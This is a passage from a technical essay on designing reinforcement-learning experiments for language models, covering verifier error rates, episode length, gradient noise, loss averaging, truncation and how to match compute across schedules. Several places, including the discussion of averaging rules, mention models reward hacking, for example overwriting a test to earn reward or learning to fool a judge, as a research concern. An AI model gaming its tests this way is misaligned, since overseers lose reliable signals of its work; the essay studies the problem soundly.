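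All the adjustments in this section become wrong as the error rates change. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.98 while the false-negative rate falls to zero, J drops to 0.02, and at a success rate of 60% the relative gap is 0.11. Restoring the clean signal-to-noise ratio would then take about 80 times as many episodes, so doubling the batch based on the initial rates would correct for almost none of the loss.

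When an exact grader is available, re-estimating the false-positive rate requires no extra generation. Egashira and colleagues scored the 256 training rollouts of every update with both graders. If 150 of those rollouts are wrong and the false-positive rate is 0.1, the rate can be estimated to within about 2.5 percentage points from one update, and to within about one percentage point by averaging ten updates.

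When grading every response exactly is impractical, the verifier's error rate can be estimated from a random sample. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* sends 10% of rejected responses to a second verifier and keeps a moving average of the result. If the first verifier accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and the second overturns 10 of the 60 it checks, the estimated number of wrongful rejections is 100 and the false-negative rate is 100/500, or 0.2. This calculation assumes that every acceptance was correct, which is reasonable for a strict answer checker but not for a judge that the model may learn to fool. Accepted responses should therefore be sampled too, because checking only rejections would miss a rising false-positive rate.

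## How longer episodes change updates, tokens and gradient noise

Lengthening episodes changes the set of rollouts a model learns from, whereas verifier errors change how much it learns from a given set. For the same number of tokens, the model completes fewer episodes, receives fewer rewards and, at a given batch size, makes fewer updates. Each reward also applies to more tokens, so more actions get credit or blame for an outcome they didn't affect, which makes the gradient noisier. The formula that averages the loss may also weight tokens differently in long and short episodes. If a model hacks more after training on long episodes, any of these side effects could be the reason.

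### More tokens for each reward

In the earlier example with equal token budgets, the run with long episodes completed a quarter as many episodes as the run with short ones. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, so the long run can get at most a quarter of the short run's maximum feedback.

Longer episodes also make the gradient noisier. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the plain policy gradient, which for one episode is the reward times a sum with one term per token. Each term is the gradient of that token's log-probability and has an average of zero, so the sum behaves like a random walk whose variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The final reward multiplies the whole sum, including the terms for tokens that did not affect the outcome.

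Suppose 50 tokens decide whether an episode succeeds, regardless of its length. Lengthening episodes from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens leaves the gradient signal unchanged but doubles the standard deviation of the noise. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many episodes, each four times as long, so it takes sixteen times as many tokens.

The true factor may be quite different from one based on length alone. If the extra tokens contain decisions that affect the outcome, the useful part of the gradient grows along with the noise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that no length-based multiplier holds in every case, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the correlation between gradient terms and the episodes the model produces.

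Li and colleagues attribute training collapse, in which the gradient norm suddenly surges and performance drops, to this noise. Collapse often comes after hundreds of successful updates. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, weights every response in a group equally, although their gradient sums differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues replaced it with a baseline that changes from token to token and gives more weight to responses with larger accumulated gradients. An 8-billion-parameter model then trained stably where the comparison methods collapsed, and groups of 4 performed as well as groups of 32. They changed the baseline but not the tasks, so their result suggests that gradient noise, rather than length itself, caused the collapses.

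### A straight line with an intercept

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the cost of a longer horizon for credit assignment. They left the task alone and varied only the discount rate γ, with the smoothing parameter λ at 1. A horizon of h steps corresponds to

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

Their analysis assumes independent timesteps, meaning that nothing the model does affects what it sees next, and that episodes never end. An action then influences only its immediate reward, so any later reward credited to it is pure noise. Later rewards enter with weights γ, γ² and so on, and their variances add up to γ²/(1 − γ²) times the variance of one reward, which equals ¼(h + 1/h − 2). The covariance of the gradient is therefore approximately

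Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the spread that would remain with perfect credit assignment and Π (which absorbs the ¼) is the spread that each further step of horizon adds. If Π is a tenth of Σ, the variance grows as follows.

| Horizon h | Discount rate γ | Variance relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.882 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 0.992 | 26 |

Multiplying the horizon by 16 raises the variance by a factor of 2.4 at short horizons and 11 at long ones. Most of the noise comes from the task itself at short horizons, and credit assignment dominates only at longer ones.

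A batch c times as large cancels a c-fold rise in variance. The number of samples needed to reach a given performance should therefore rise linearly with h, with a slope and intercept that depend on the model and the performance level chosen.

To test this, Hilton and colleagues turned MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement learning task. At each step the model labels a random digit and gets an immediate reward of 1 or 0. They varied the horizon h from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions that networks of different sizes needed to reach a 1% failure rate. Plotted against h, the counts for each size lay close to a straight line, but the fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the number of interactions needed. Hilton and colleagues suspect a hyperparameter problem, perhaps a poor learning rate schedule,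 or reward normalization that weakened the KL penalty as the horizon grew.

The starting batch size also differed between horizons, because training could become unstable if the first batches were too small and the best starting size depended on the horizon. It was 16√h steps, which is 16 at the shortest horizon and 256 at the longest. The straight line therefore describes training with a batch schedule partly adapted to each horizon. An experimenter who uses the same batch size at every horizon might see a larger penalty for long horizons.

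The assumption of independent timesteps limits the result more seriously, because it removes any need for exploration and makes distant rewards worthless as evidence about an action. But when an agent repairs software, the reward at the end is often the only evidence about its early choices, so a shorter horizon would remove signal as well as noise. Hilton and colleagues also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to be compute-efficient on the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. They consider longer task horizons a plausible reason, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the slope for language models is unknown.

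### When success itself becomes rare

Lengthening the task, rather than the horizon alone, can increase the data needed much faster than linearly. The next table shows this for the earlier example, in which every step must be right and each is right 90% of the time. It gives the data needed to learn about one step at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, assuming a plain policy gradient with the mean reward as baseline, a separate skill for each step and equal tokens per step.

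| Steps | Success rate | Episodes needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 19% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 64 | 0.1% | about 110 | about 1,800 |

The first fourfold increase in length barely changes the number of episodes, but the second multiplies it by about 75 because almost every attempt now fails whatever the model does at the step in question. *From Outcomes to Actions* likewise argues that the variance in what follows an action can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 0.25, so the growth must be relative to a shrinking signal.

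*From Outcomes to Actions* adds that the usual ways of reducing variance work less well in long interactions. A group's mean reward estimates how well the model does from the prompt onwards. By the twentieth tool call, each attempt has reached a different situation, so the mean is no longer a good estimate of how well the model will do from there.

Failed attempts at long tasks often contain good work. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on household tasks in a text game. Fewer than 27% of its attempts succeeded fully. Between 39% and 47% completed at least one milestone but not the task, and they earned zero reward, the same as attempts that achieved nothing. In GRPO, a failed attempt in a group with at least one success gets a negative advantage, which applies equally to its good and bad steps. A useful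 step therefore becomes more likely when it occurs in a success and less likely when it occurs in such a failure, and the share of the gradient that survived this cancellation fell below 20%. Because these failures do affect the update, the paper's statement that all failed attempts, over 73% of the total, provide no learning signal is too strong.

### Turn limits in agent training

Several of these effects appeared when Shen and colleagues trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Because the agents learned only from their own successful episodes, the limit determined which behaviour they could copy. The 5-turn agent learned only from quick successes, and in tests it often stopped too early although it had 30 turns available. The 20-turn agent's successes included detours, so it initially learned to go back or try random links.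 Longer limits helped on a complex content-management site and made little difference on a simpler discussion forum. The test set had only 62 tasks, so each task accounts for 1.6 percentage points and small differences are weak evidence.

Shen and colleagues say that a lower learning rate can reduce the 5-turn agent's decline but doesn't make up for its shortage of training data. Their larger experiments largely avoid this shortage because each update used 512 successful episodes, regardless of the turn limit.

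| Benchmark | Untrained | 10-turn limit | 30-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 55.8% | 59.1% | 45.2% |
| WebArena | 18.3% | 23.8% | 19.0% |

The 30-turn agent did worse than the 10-turn agent on both benchmarks and ended 10.6 points below the untrained model on one of them. A shortage of successful episodes per update cannot explain this. Each update probably also covered more tokens, because the episodes were longer. Noisier credit assignment is still a good candidate explanation, as is the aimless exploration it may have reinforced.

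In *Elastic Horizon*, every run had 200 updates with a batch size of 16, so the number of updates was the same at each level but the number of tokens differed. The figures are average success rates over eight attempts per task.

| Model | Benchmark | 15-turn limit | 50-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AppWorld | 21.5% | 31.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | AppWorld | 56.6% | 65.8% |
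| 7 billion parameters | BFCL | 66.9% | 60.4% (unstable) |
| 14 billion parameters | BFCL | 68.8% | 64.1% |

AppWorld tasks require an agent to coordinate several simulated apps, and many probably can't be finished in 15 turns. In a wider sweep of turn limits with the smaller model, validation reward rose from about 17% at 10 turns to about 60% at 30 turns, then stayed flat up to 60 turns. The advantage of 50 turns over 15 on AppWorld may therefore come mostly from giving the agent enough turns to finish, not from a change in how the model learns.

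BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, needs fewer turns, and there the longer limit mainly increased compute and instability. How much it hurt performance depends on the measure. In the sweep, which tracked the best of eight attempts, BFCL scores were still flat at 50 turns. For the smaller model in the table, the gap between the limits is 6.5 points on the average attempt but only 3.3 on the best of eight. Training with the long limit may have reduced the model's consistency more than its capability.

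Long episodes can also harm training when noisy credit from a single reward is not the cause. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model provides a training signal for each token the student writes. A run with a fixed limit of 75 turns started about level with a 25-turn run, then got worse on validation tasks even as its training loss fell. Because the student did not depend on one final reward, spreading that reward over more tokens cannot explain the decline. *Long-MDR* suggests that extra turns early in training mostly prolong failing attempts, which fills the training data with situations of little value.

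*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* uses supervised learning, which removes the problem of assigning credit to individual actions. Its smaller models trained for 100 updates of eight actions each at every workflow length. Those 800 actions made up 200 complete workflows of 4 operations, 100 of 8 or 50 of 16.

After this training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 20 of 20 test workflows at the two shorter lengths and 17 of 20 at the longest. Compounding errors alone could account for much of this gap. The model chose correctly on 99.4% of single steps in the longest workflows, and at that accuracy it would get through 4 steps without a mistake 98% of the time and 16 steps 91% of the time. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that long workflows are harder to learn, or that 50 are too few.

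### How the loss weights each token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the loss formula decides how much each token counts. The original formula averages per sequence. It takes the mean over the tokens of each response, then the mean over the G responses in the group:

(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) × Σₜ Lᵢₜ

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i and Lᵢₜ is the loss for its token t. The main alternative averages per token, dividing the sum over all tokens by their total number N:

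(1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ Lᵢₜ

For a group with one response of 2,000 tokens and one of 8,000, the weights differ as follows.

| Averaging | Short response's share | Long response's share | One long token relative to one short token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Per token | 20% | 80% | 1 |

This choice matters much less if every episode at a level has the same length. Per-sequence averaging then divides the whole gradient by a constant, which Adam largely cancels, so the division does not make a separate run on episodes four times as long learn at a quarter of the speed. The weighting matters when lengths differ within a run. If a batch mixes long and short tasks, it also matters whether N counts the tokens of one group or of the whole batch, because long tasks outweigh short ones only when N counts the whole batch.

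*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that per-sequence and per-token averaging each introduce a different bias. With pass-or-fail rewards, the positive and negative advantages in a group sum to zero. Per-sequence averaging preserves this balance but reduces the influence of each token in a long response. Per-token averaging multiplies the total advantage on each side by that side's average response length, so if failures are twice as long as successes, the push away from failures is twice as strong as the push towards successes.

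The turn limit can change this imbalance sharply. Suppose successes take 6 turns on average and failures run until the limit. Under per-token averaging, failures outweigh successes by 1.7 to 1 at a limit of 10 turns and by 8.3 to 1 at a limit of 50. Per-sequence averaging keeps the two sides equal, but the limit still affects the weight of each token, and a token in a 50-turn failure has less than an eighth of the weight of a token in a success.

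A reward hack may be much shorter than an honest solution. Suppose overwriting a test takes 3 turns, solving the problem takes 30, and both earn the same advantage. Per-sequence averaging then gives each token of the hack ten times the weight of a token in the honest solution, while per-token averaging gives the honest episode as a whole ten times the weight of the hack. The averaging rule could therefore affect how fast a model learns to hack, and the effect could vary with episode length.

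Huang and colleagues compared the rules on mathematics problems, using two models and two training sets, with 500 updates per run. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks at the last update.

| Model | Training set | Per sequence | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% |
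| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging suits the larger model, whose response lengths vary more, and per-sequence averaging suits the smaller one, whose failures are longer relative to its successes. There are exceptions in both the last-update results, where per-sequence averaging led for the larger model on one training set, and peak accuracy, where per-token averaging was slightly ahead for the smaller model on Polaris. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, since only two models were compared. The differences of 1 to 3 points show that the averaging rule can matter as much as many effects an experimenter might attribute to episode length.

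The averaging rule can also change episode length. Per-sequence averaging gives each token in a short response more weight, which favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) infers that high accuracy should shorten responses and low accuracy should lengthen them. It describes the effect as small in GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. If a less reliable verifier slows learning and so keeps accuracy low, it could lengthen responses, and an experiment on verifiability would then also vary length.

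*Learning When to Think* (2026) uses per-token averaging for a related reason. It trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and per-sequence averaging would have weakened learning from the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

### Length limits as a source of wrong rewards

Most training programs cut off a response that reaches the length limit and give it a reward of zero. That zero is a false negative if the response would have ended in a correct answer, though it is arguably correct if the model will always have to work within that limit. A limit that cuts off 40% of responses regardless of quality has a false-negative rate of 0.4, so J is 0.6 even with a perfect answer checker. If the limit cuts off only 5%, J is 0.95. Comparing the two limits therefore varies verifiability as well as episode length.

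These errors are systematic, because they depend on length, and a model can learn to avoid them. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of responses. The report splits training accuracy on each problem into two factors:

accuracy = share of responses completed × accuracy of completed responses

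Training accuracy rose during the first 100 steps mainly because the model learned to finish more of its responses in time. The accuracy of completed responses fell sharply over the same period and only later began to recover. The reward curve alone was therefore a misleading measure of the model's progress in mathematics.

*DAPO* (2025) recommends excluding truncated responses from the loss because a penalty for length alone can punish sound reasoning. But exclusion also removes the penalty for exceeding the limit, which changes the model's incentives. When the Skywork team removed truncated responses from both the group statistics and the loss, the accuracy of completed responses rose, but the share of truncated responses grew and overall training accuracy fell. The Skywork report describes the result as a form of reward hacking. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, models trained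 with and without the exclusion were equally accurate.

*DAPO* also offers a graded penalty, which falls linearly from 0 to −1 as a response approaches the limit. This rewards brevity, but only at levels where responses come close to the limit.

The best treatment of truncated responses seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them helped at short limits, helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. In the final stage of its mathematics training, the run that kept the truncation penalty scored 0.3 to 3.0 points higher on every reported measure. Using the same truncation rule at every length is therefore consistent, but it may help training at one length and hurt it at another.

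Agents can hit a second limit, the amount of text the model can process at once (its context). *LexiHorizon* (2026) points out that accumulated search results can fill the context before the agent gives a final answer, so the episode ends without any feedback on the outcome. Raising the turn limit from 50 to 100 doesn't help an agent whose context is full after 40 turns. Some programs drop old material to save space. *LexiHorizon* keeps the agent's reasoning and actions but only its recent tool outputs in full, and Shen and colleagues kept only the last three observations. Late in a long episode, such an agent acts without much of what it saw earlier, which rarely happens in short episodes.

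### Episode length drifts during training

Budgets based on starting lengths can be badly wrong because lengths change during training. During Skywork's first stage, average response length, measured with a limit of 32,000 tokens, fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. It rose again after the team raised the training limit. In *Elastic Horizon*, the larger model's token use per update on AppWorld peaked at around update 140 of 200 under ordinary GRPO, so neither the first nor the last updates would have given a good estimate of the total. Shen and colleagues' agents took fewer turns over time under a limit of 10 and more under a limit of 30, so the difference in episode length between the two settings grew during training.

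Suppose an experimenter gives two levels 51.2 million tokens each and expects 100 updates from both. At the start, each update uses 256 episodes of 2,000 tokens at the short level and 64 episodes of 8,000 at the long level. Over 100 updates, the short episodes would grow steadily to 6,000 tokens, while the long ones shrink to 4,000 and then stay there. The short level runs out of tokens after about 62 updates and the long level after 150. The long level therefore gets 2.4 times as many updates, and its final episodes are shorter than the short level's.

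Fixing the number of updates instead makes the token count differ between levels. With 100 updates each, the short level would use 102.4 million tokens and the long level 38.4 million. How much this matters depends on the task. The Skywork team compared a run that had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout with one that began at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 at step 540. Both reached about 60% on a mathematics competition test, so the extra tokens made little difference to the final score, and the second run took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. Partway through training, however, the runs differed in both accuracy and response length, so a comparison at step 600 would have measured the effect of the schedule as much as that of the limit.

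Gradient noise can also change during a run. Hilton and colleagues speculate that a task's effective horizon grows as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to skills with later rewards. So a batch size that gives two levels similar gradient noise at the start may not do so by the end, even if the turn limits stay fixed.

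## Matching compute, samples and updates across episode lengths

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether training on longer episodes makes a model more likely to hack its reward. Her short episodes average 2,000 tokens and her long ones 8,000. At the short level she plans 200 updates of 512 episodes each, or about 205 million tokens. She cannot give the long level the same number of episodes and also the same number of tokens, so every schedule open to her leaves something unequal. (The lengths here stay constant during training to keep the arithmetic simple, although in practice they drift.)

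### Three schedules for the long level

| Schedule | Episodes per update | Updates | Total episodes | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short level | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 205 million |
| Long, equal episodes | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 819 million |
| Long, few updates | 512 | 50 | 25,600 | 205 million |
| Long, small batch | 128 | 200 | 25,600 | 205 million |

The equal-episode schedule gives both levels the same number of rewards, updates and prompts, and both can use the same learning-rate schedule. It does not match tokens, and the long level uses four times as many. It suits a researcher studying whether a thousand attempts at long tasks shape a model differently from a thousand attempts at short ones, but it is a poor guide for a developer who pays by the token. The fixed-limit runs in *Elastic Horizon* use this schedule. Once the turn limit was high enough for reward to level off,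 raising the limit further brought no measurable gain, although the compute per update kept rising linearly.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which trained models of four sizes to bargain as sellers, also gave every run 128 episodes per update. Average dialogue length ranged from 9.9 to 12.8 turns across models, and the largest model used about 13 times as much compute per update as the smallest. The paper describes its budget as matched in steps, not compute, which is the right description for any design that equalizes episodes.

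The few-updates schedule holds tokens and batch size fixed, so the long level gets a quarter of the updates and a quarter of the rewards. This is the natural comparison for a developer with a fixed token budget and a batch size that suits her hardware. However, if the model trained on long episodes hacks less, it may only have stopped earlier on its learning curve.

The small-batch schedule keeps both tokens and updates equal across episode lengths by averaging each update over 128 long episodes. The long level still gets only a quarter as many rewards in total as the short level, and each gradient is about twice as noisy as it would be with 512 long episodes. The schedule is a weak test of whether missing updates explain a result from the few-updates schedule, for a reason that depends on the learning rate.

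Whichever schedule she chooses, the size of the budget can decide which level comes out ahead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R of their runs to a curve in compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain is reached, and s the steepness. In the same paper, raising the generation length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling, and the long run eventually overtook the short one. As an invented example, suppose R₀ = 0.2 and s = 1 for both lengths, with A = 0.5 and C_mid = 1 for short episodes and A = 0.6 and C_mid = 3 for long ones. Short episodes lead by 35% to 30% at C = 1, the two tie at C = 5, and long episodes lead by 51% to 47% at C = 10. Because the curves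 may cross, an equal-compute comparison at one budget may not show which length leads at other budgets.

### Equal tokens is not equal compute

The usual estimate charges a model with N parameters about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, and about 6N for each token it trains on, since the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward one:

operations ≈ 2N × (tokens in generation) + 6N × (tokens in training)

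If the program trains once on everything the model generates, the total is 8N operations per token. A KL penalty needs another forward pass through the reference model, which raises the total to 10N, the figure that *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 8N, the short level in the example takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the long level with an equal number of episodes takes at least four times that.

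The number of episodes is an even worse proxy for compute. *Evaluation and Restoration* compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which only generate tokens and so use 2N operations per token. The evolution runs drew 90,000 rollouts and the GRPO runs drew 19,200, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations in total, because it used five times as many per token and its rollouts were longer.

Discarding groups with identical rewards also changes the compute used per generated token. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, generation accounted for 89% of operations and training for 11%. By the formula, the model must have processed about 24 tokens during generation for each one it trained on. The program dropped uniform groups before training, and its count of generation tokens includes the text the model read as well as what it wrote. Long tasks with rare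 successes produce more uniform groups. If 90% of tokens remain after filtering at the short level and 30% at the long one, each generated token takes 7.4N operations at the short level and 3.8N at the long one. Matching the two levels on generated tokens would then give the short one about twice as much compute.

The 2N estimate also omits attention, the part of the network that compares each new token with all earlier ones. Attention uses more operations per token as the text gets longer. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds about 4% to the operations for an average token in a 2,000-token episode, 15% in an 8,000-token episode and 59% in a 32,000-token one. With the same number of tokens, the long level in the example therefore uses about 11% more operations than the short one. To equalize operations under the few-updates schedule, the experimenter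 would stop at 45 updates instead of 50. Many experiments can ignore a difference this small, but at 32,000 tokens the excess over the short level would be 53%.

The discrepancy is larger for agents if the software reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn instead of storing intermediate results. With 500 tokens per turn, the model processes 5,000 tokens in a 4-turn episode and 68,000 in a 16-turn episode. The longer transcript has 4 times as many tokens, but the model processes nearly 14 times as many. Matching experiments on "equal tokens" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter says whether she counts transcript tokens or processed tokens.

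Grading also uses compute. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learned to write hints for a second model, whose judged answers supplied the reward. A typical training step took about 413 seconds, of which judging took 85 and the weight update 10. Replacing a test program with a judge of that kind increases the compute needed for each episode, and a judge that reads full transcripts needs more for long ones. *Evaluation and Restoration* leaves judge calls out of its totals, and notes that a harmful response with a reasoning trace needed two calls. The compute used for grading therefore depended on the behaviour under study, so a budget that included it would have allowed fewer episodes at a level where the model misbehaved more.

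### What equal wall-clock time measures

Tool use often adds time but little computation. *Sandman* (2026) describes software-repair training in which each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, and a second sandbox runs the tests that determine the reward. Training continues on finished episodes while others wait, but a waiting episode still occupies a slot, so fewer episodes finish per hour when sandboxes are slow. Long episodes with many commands are more prone to these delays.

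Long text is slow to generate even without tools. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must load stored data about all the earlier ones. *Sparrow* (2026) reports that the total data loaded grows with the square of the generation length, and that generation often takes over 90% of training time. The long level may therefore take much more than 11% longer to run, even though it uses only 11% more operations.

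Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two things that a clock measures:

progress per hour = progress per sample × samples per hour

Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, using the same hardware at every batch size. Runs with 128 and 1,024 prompts per batch both took 122,880 responses to reach about 77% accuracy, but the first needed 11.9 hours and the second 8.4. Comparing them at equal hours would make the larger batch seem to teach the model more, when it only kept the hardware busier. In a separate PPO workload, collecting a batch of 1,024 responses took 68 seconds and collecting 256 took 39, so four small batches took 2.3 times as long as one large one. A small-batch schedule should therefore run slower than one with fewer updates on the same number of tokens.

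The time a training run takes depends on software as well as hardware. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, and one of their largest efficiency gains came from a training program that left processors idle less often, so runs reached a similar ceiling in less time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research, rejects wall-clock budgets for this reason and because they depend on how many agents work in parallel. It counts cumulative input and output tokens instead.

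A developer who has rented a cluster for a week needs to know which episode length gives the better model in that time, but the answer depends on her cluster and software. Someone with a faster sandbox service could repeat the experiment and get the opposite ranking, with no change in how the model learns.

### Retuning the learning rate

The small-batch schedule cuts the batch to a quarter, so the learning rate needs to change too. For plain gradient descent, it should change in proportion to the batch size. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) gives the intuition: two updates with batch size n and learning rate α have nearly the same effect as one update with batch size 2n and learning rate 2α, as long as the weights change little between the two updates.

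Adam needs a smaller change because it divides each step by the typical size of the gradient. When noise dominates, that size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Quartering the batch doubles the noise, and Adam's average step halves of its own accord. But four small updates must replace one large one, so each should make a quarter of the progress. The learning rate has to supply the remaining factor of a half:

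η(B) = η₀ × √(B/B₀)

A learning rate of 1e-6 at 512 episodes per update thus becomes 5e-7 at 128.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three rules for scaling the learning rate with batch size, raising the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts. The square-root rule learned faster than a constant learning rate and avoided the instability of a proportional one. Li, Wang and colleagues then tested the limits of the square-root rule, with eight responses per prompt. Plotted against the number of responses, the learning curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch stayed roughly within a percentage point of one another. The curves for 2,048 and 4,096 prompts diverged, and those runs needed 60% more responses to reach the target. The relevant batch size here is the total number of responses, since 128 prompts with 8 responses each learned at about the same rate as 64 prompts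 with 16.

Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without retuning the learning rate meant the model needed 67% more responses. The models were evaluated only at intervals, so the true increase could be as low as 50%, and the retuned run may have needed up to a third more responses than the original. The difference between the retuned and untuned runs is still too large to dismiss.

The rule also shows what the small-batch schedule can achieve. The next table applies the noise-dominated approximation for Adam to the long level. It gives progress and squared random drift as multiples of their values at the short level, and assumes for now that a long episode is no noisier than a short one.

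| Long schedule | Learning rate | Average progress | Squared random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal episodes | η | 1 | 1 |
| Few updates | η | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small batch, not retuned | η | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small batch, retuned | η/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After retuning, 200 small updates have about the same effect as 50 large ones, and the model still learns from the same 25,600 rewards. If matching updates this way gives the same result as before, that result shows little about whether the long level was undertrained. Without retuning, the 200 updates produce more progress but also four times as much drift. The equal-episode schedule is a more informative second set of runs because it is the only one that supplies the missing rewards, though it also uses the most compute.

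Some evidence suggests that batch size matters even after a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with larger batches learned more slowly at first but reached a higher performance ceiling. Small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on problems like the training ones still rose. These findings need not contradict those of Li, Wang and colleagues, who compared learning over a much shorter stretch of training. They are a reason to be cautious about the small-batch schedule when studying behaviour that the training problems do not measure.

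### Clipping and the age of the anchor

PPO also depends on batch size in a way that adjusting the learning rate does not correct. It limits each change in the model by comparing the current model with a recent copy, using either clipping or a KL penalty. In standard PPO, the recent copy is the model that generated the current batch. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman realized that this copy serves two unrelated purposes. It is used to correct for the rollouts having come from a slightly different model, and to limit how fast the model can change.

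The first job requires the exact model that generated the data, but any recent model can serve for the second. The anchor's important property is its age, measured in samples. An experimenter who cuts the batch to a quarter of its size also refreshes the anchor after a quarter as many samples. A newer anchor is closer to the current model, so the same clipping threshold or penalty restrains the current model less and lets it change more per sample.

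Their remedy is to use a moving average of the model's past weights as the anchor and to adjust how far back it reaches. When the batch shrinks by a factor c, the full list of changes is as follows:

- Divide Adam's learning rate by √c.
- Multiply the average age of the anchor, in updates, by c. With a decay rate β_prox for the moving average, that age is 1/(1 − β_prox) − 1. For c = 4, their default of 0.889 (8 updates) becomes about 0.970 (32 updates).
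- If the program normalizes advantages with running statistics, estimate these over c times as many batches.
- Optionally, raise Adam's own two decay rates to the power 1/c.

The method also requires a single pass over each batch of data. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman tested it on 16 video games with PPG, a relative of PPO that also needs the length of its training phases adjusted. They reduced the number of parallel copies of each game from 256 to 1. Final normalized scores at the largest and smallest batch sizes differed by only 0.052 on average, and by 0.019 without one outlying game that they could not explain. When they removed the changes one at a time, removing the learning-rate adjustment had the largest effect and made training with the smallest batches very unstable. Removing the anchor had a small effect at every batch size.

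Whether a language-model experiment needs the anchor adjustment depends on how many updates it makes per batch. Li, Wang and colleagues made one update per batch and aligned their curves by changing only the learning rate. With a single update on fresh data, the model has not moved away from its anchor, so clipping has little effect. Clipping has more effect when a batch is divided into several updates. The fraction of clipped tokens can serve as a warning sign. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman advise a larger batch or an older anchor if it is far below 1%, and suspect that the learning rate is too high if it is far above 10% with one pass over the data. The adjustment does not apply to the KL penalty towards the original model, which is common in language-model training, because that penalty's anchor is fixed.

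### What the rules do not cover

The experiments tested all of these rules by changing the batch size within one task. None tested whether a learning rate that suits 2,000-token episodes can be converted into one that suits 8,000-token episodes. Li, Wang and colleagues call the invariance local and say that changing the data, reward or even training stage requires a new test of alignment. The square-root rule can link the few-updates and small-batch schedules because both use long episodes, but it does not link either of them to the short-episode level.

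Longer episodes usually give noisier gradients, which probably extends the range of batch sizes over which the rule works. If noise dominates, doubling the batch should multiply the gradient norm by about 0.71. Li, Wang and colleagues saw nearly that scaling from 64 to 1,024 prompts, but the factor was 0.82 between 2,048 and 4,096, where the learning curves had already separated. An experimenter can roughly check whether each episode length is in the noise-dominated range by measuring gradient norms at two batch sizes before the main runs. Finding the best learning rate for each length still takes a search.

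A search may also find that the best batch size depends on the budget. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tuned agents in two game environments at compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. The best batch size grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 for each fourfold increase in compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. This does not conflict with the square-root rule, because the rule describes how to preserve a learning curve when the batch size changes, while Zheng and colleagues looked for the best pair of settings at each budget. An equal-episode comparison gives the long level four times the compute, so its best batch size may be larger than the short level's even if the tasks are otherwise identical.

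### Learning-rate schedules

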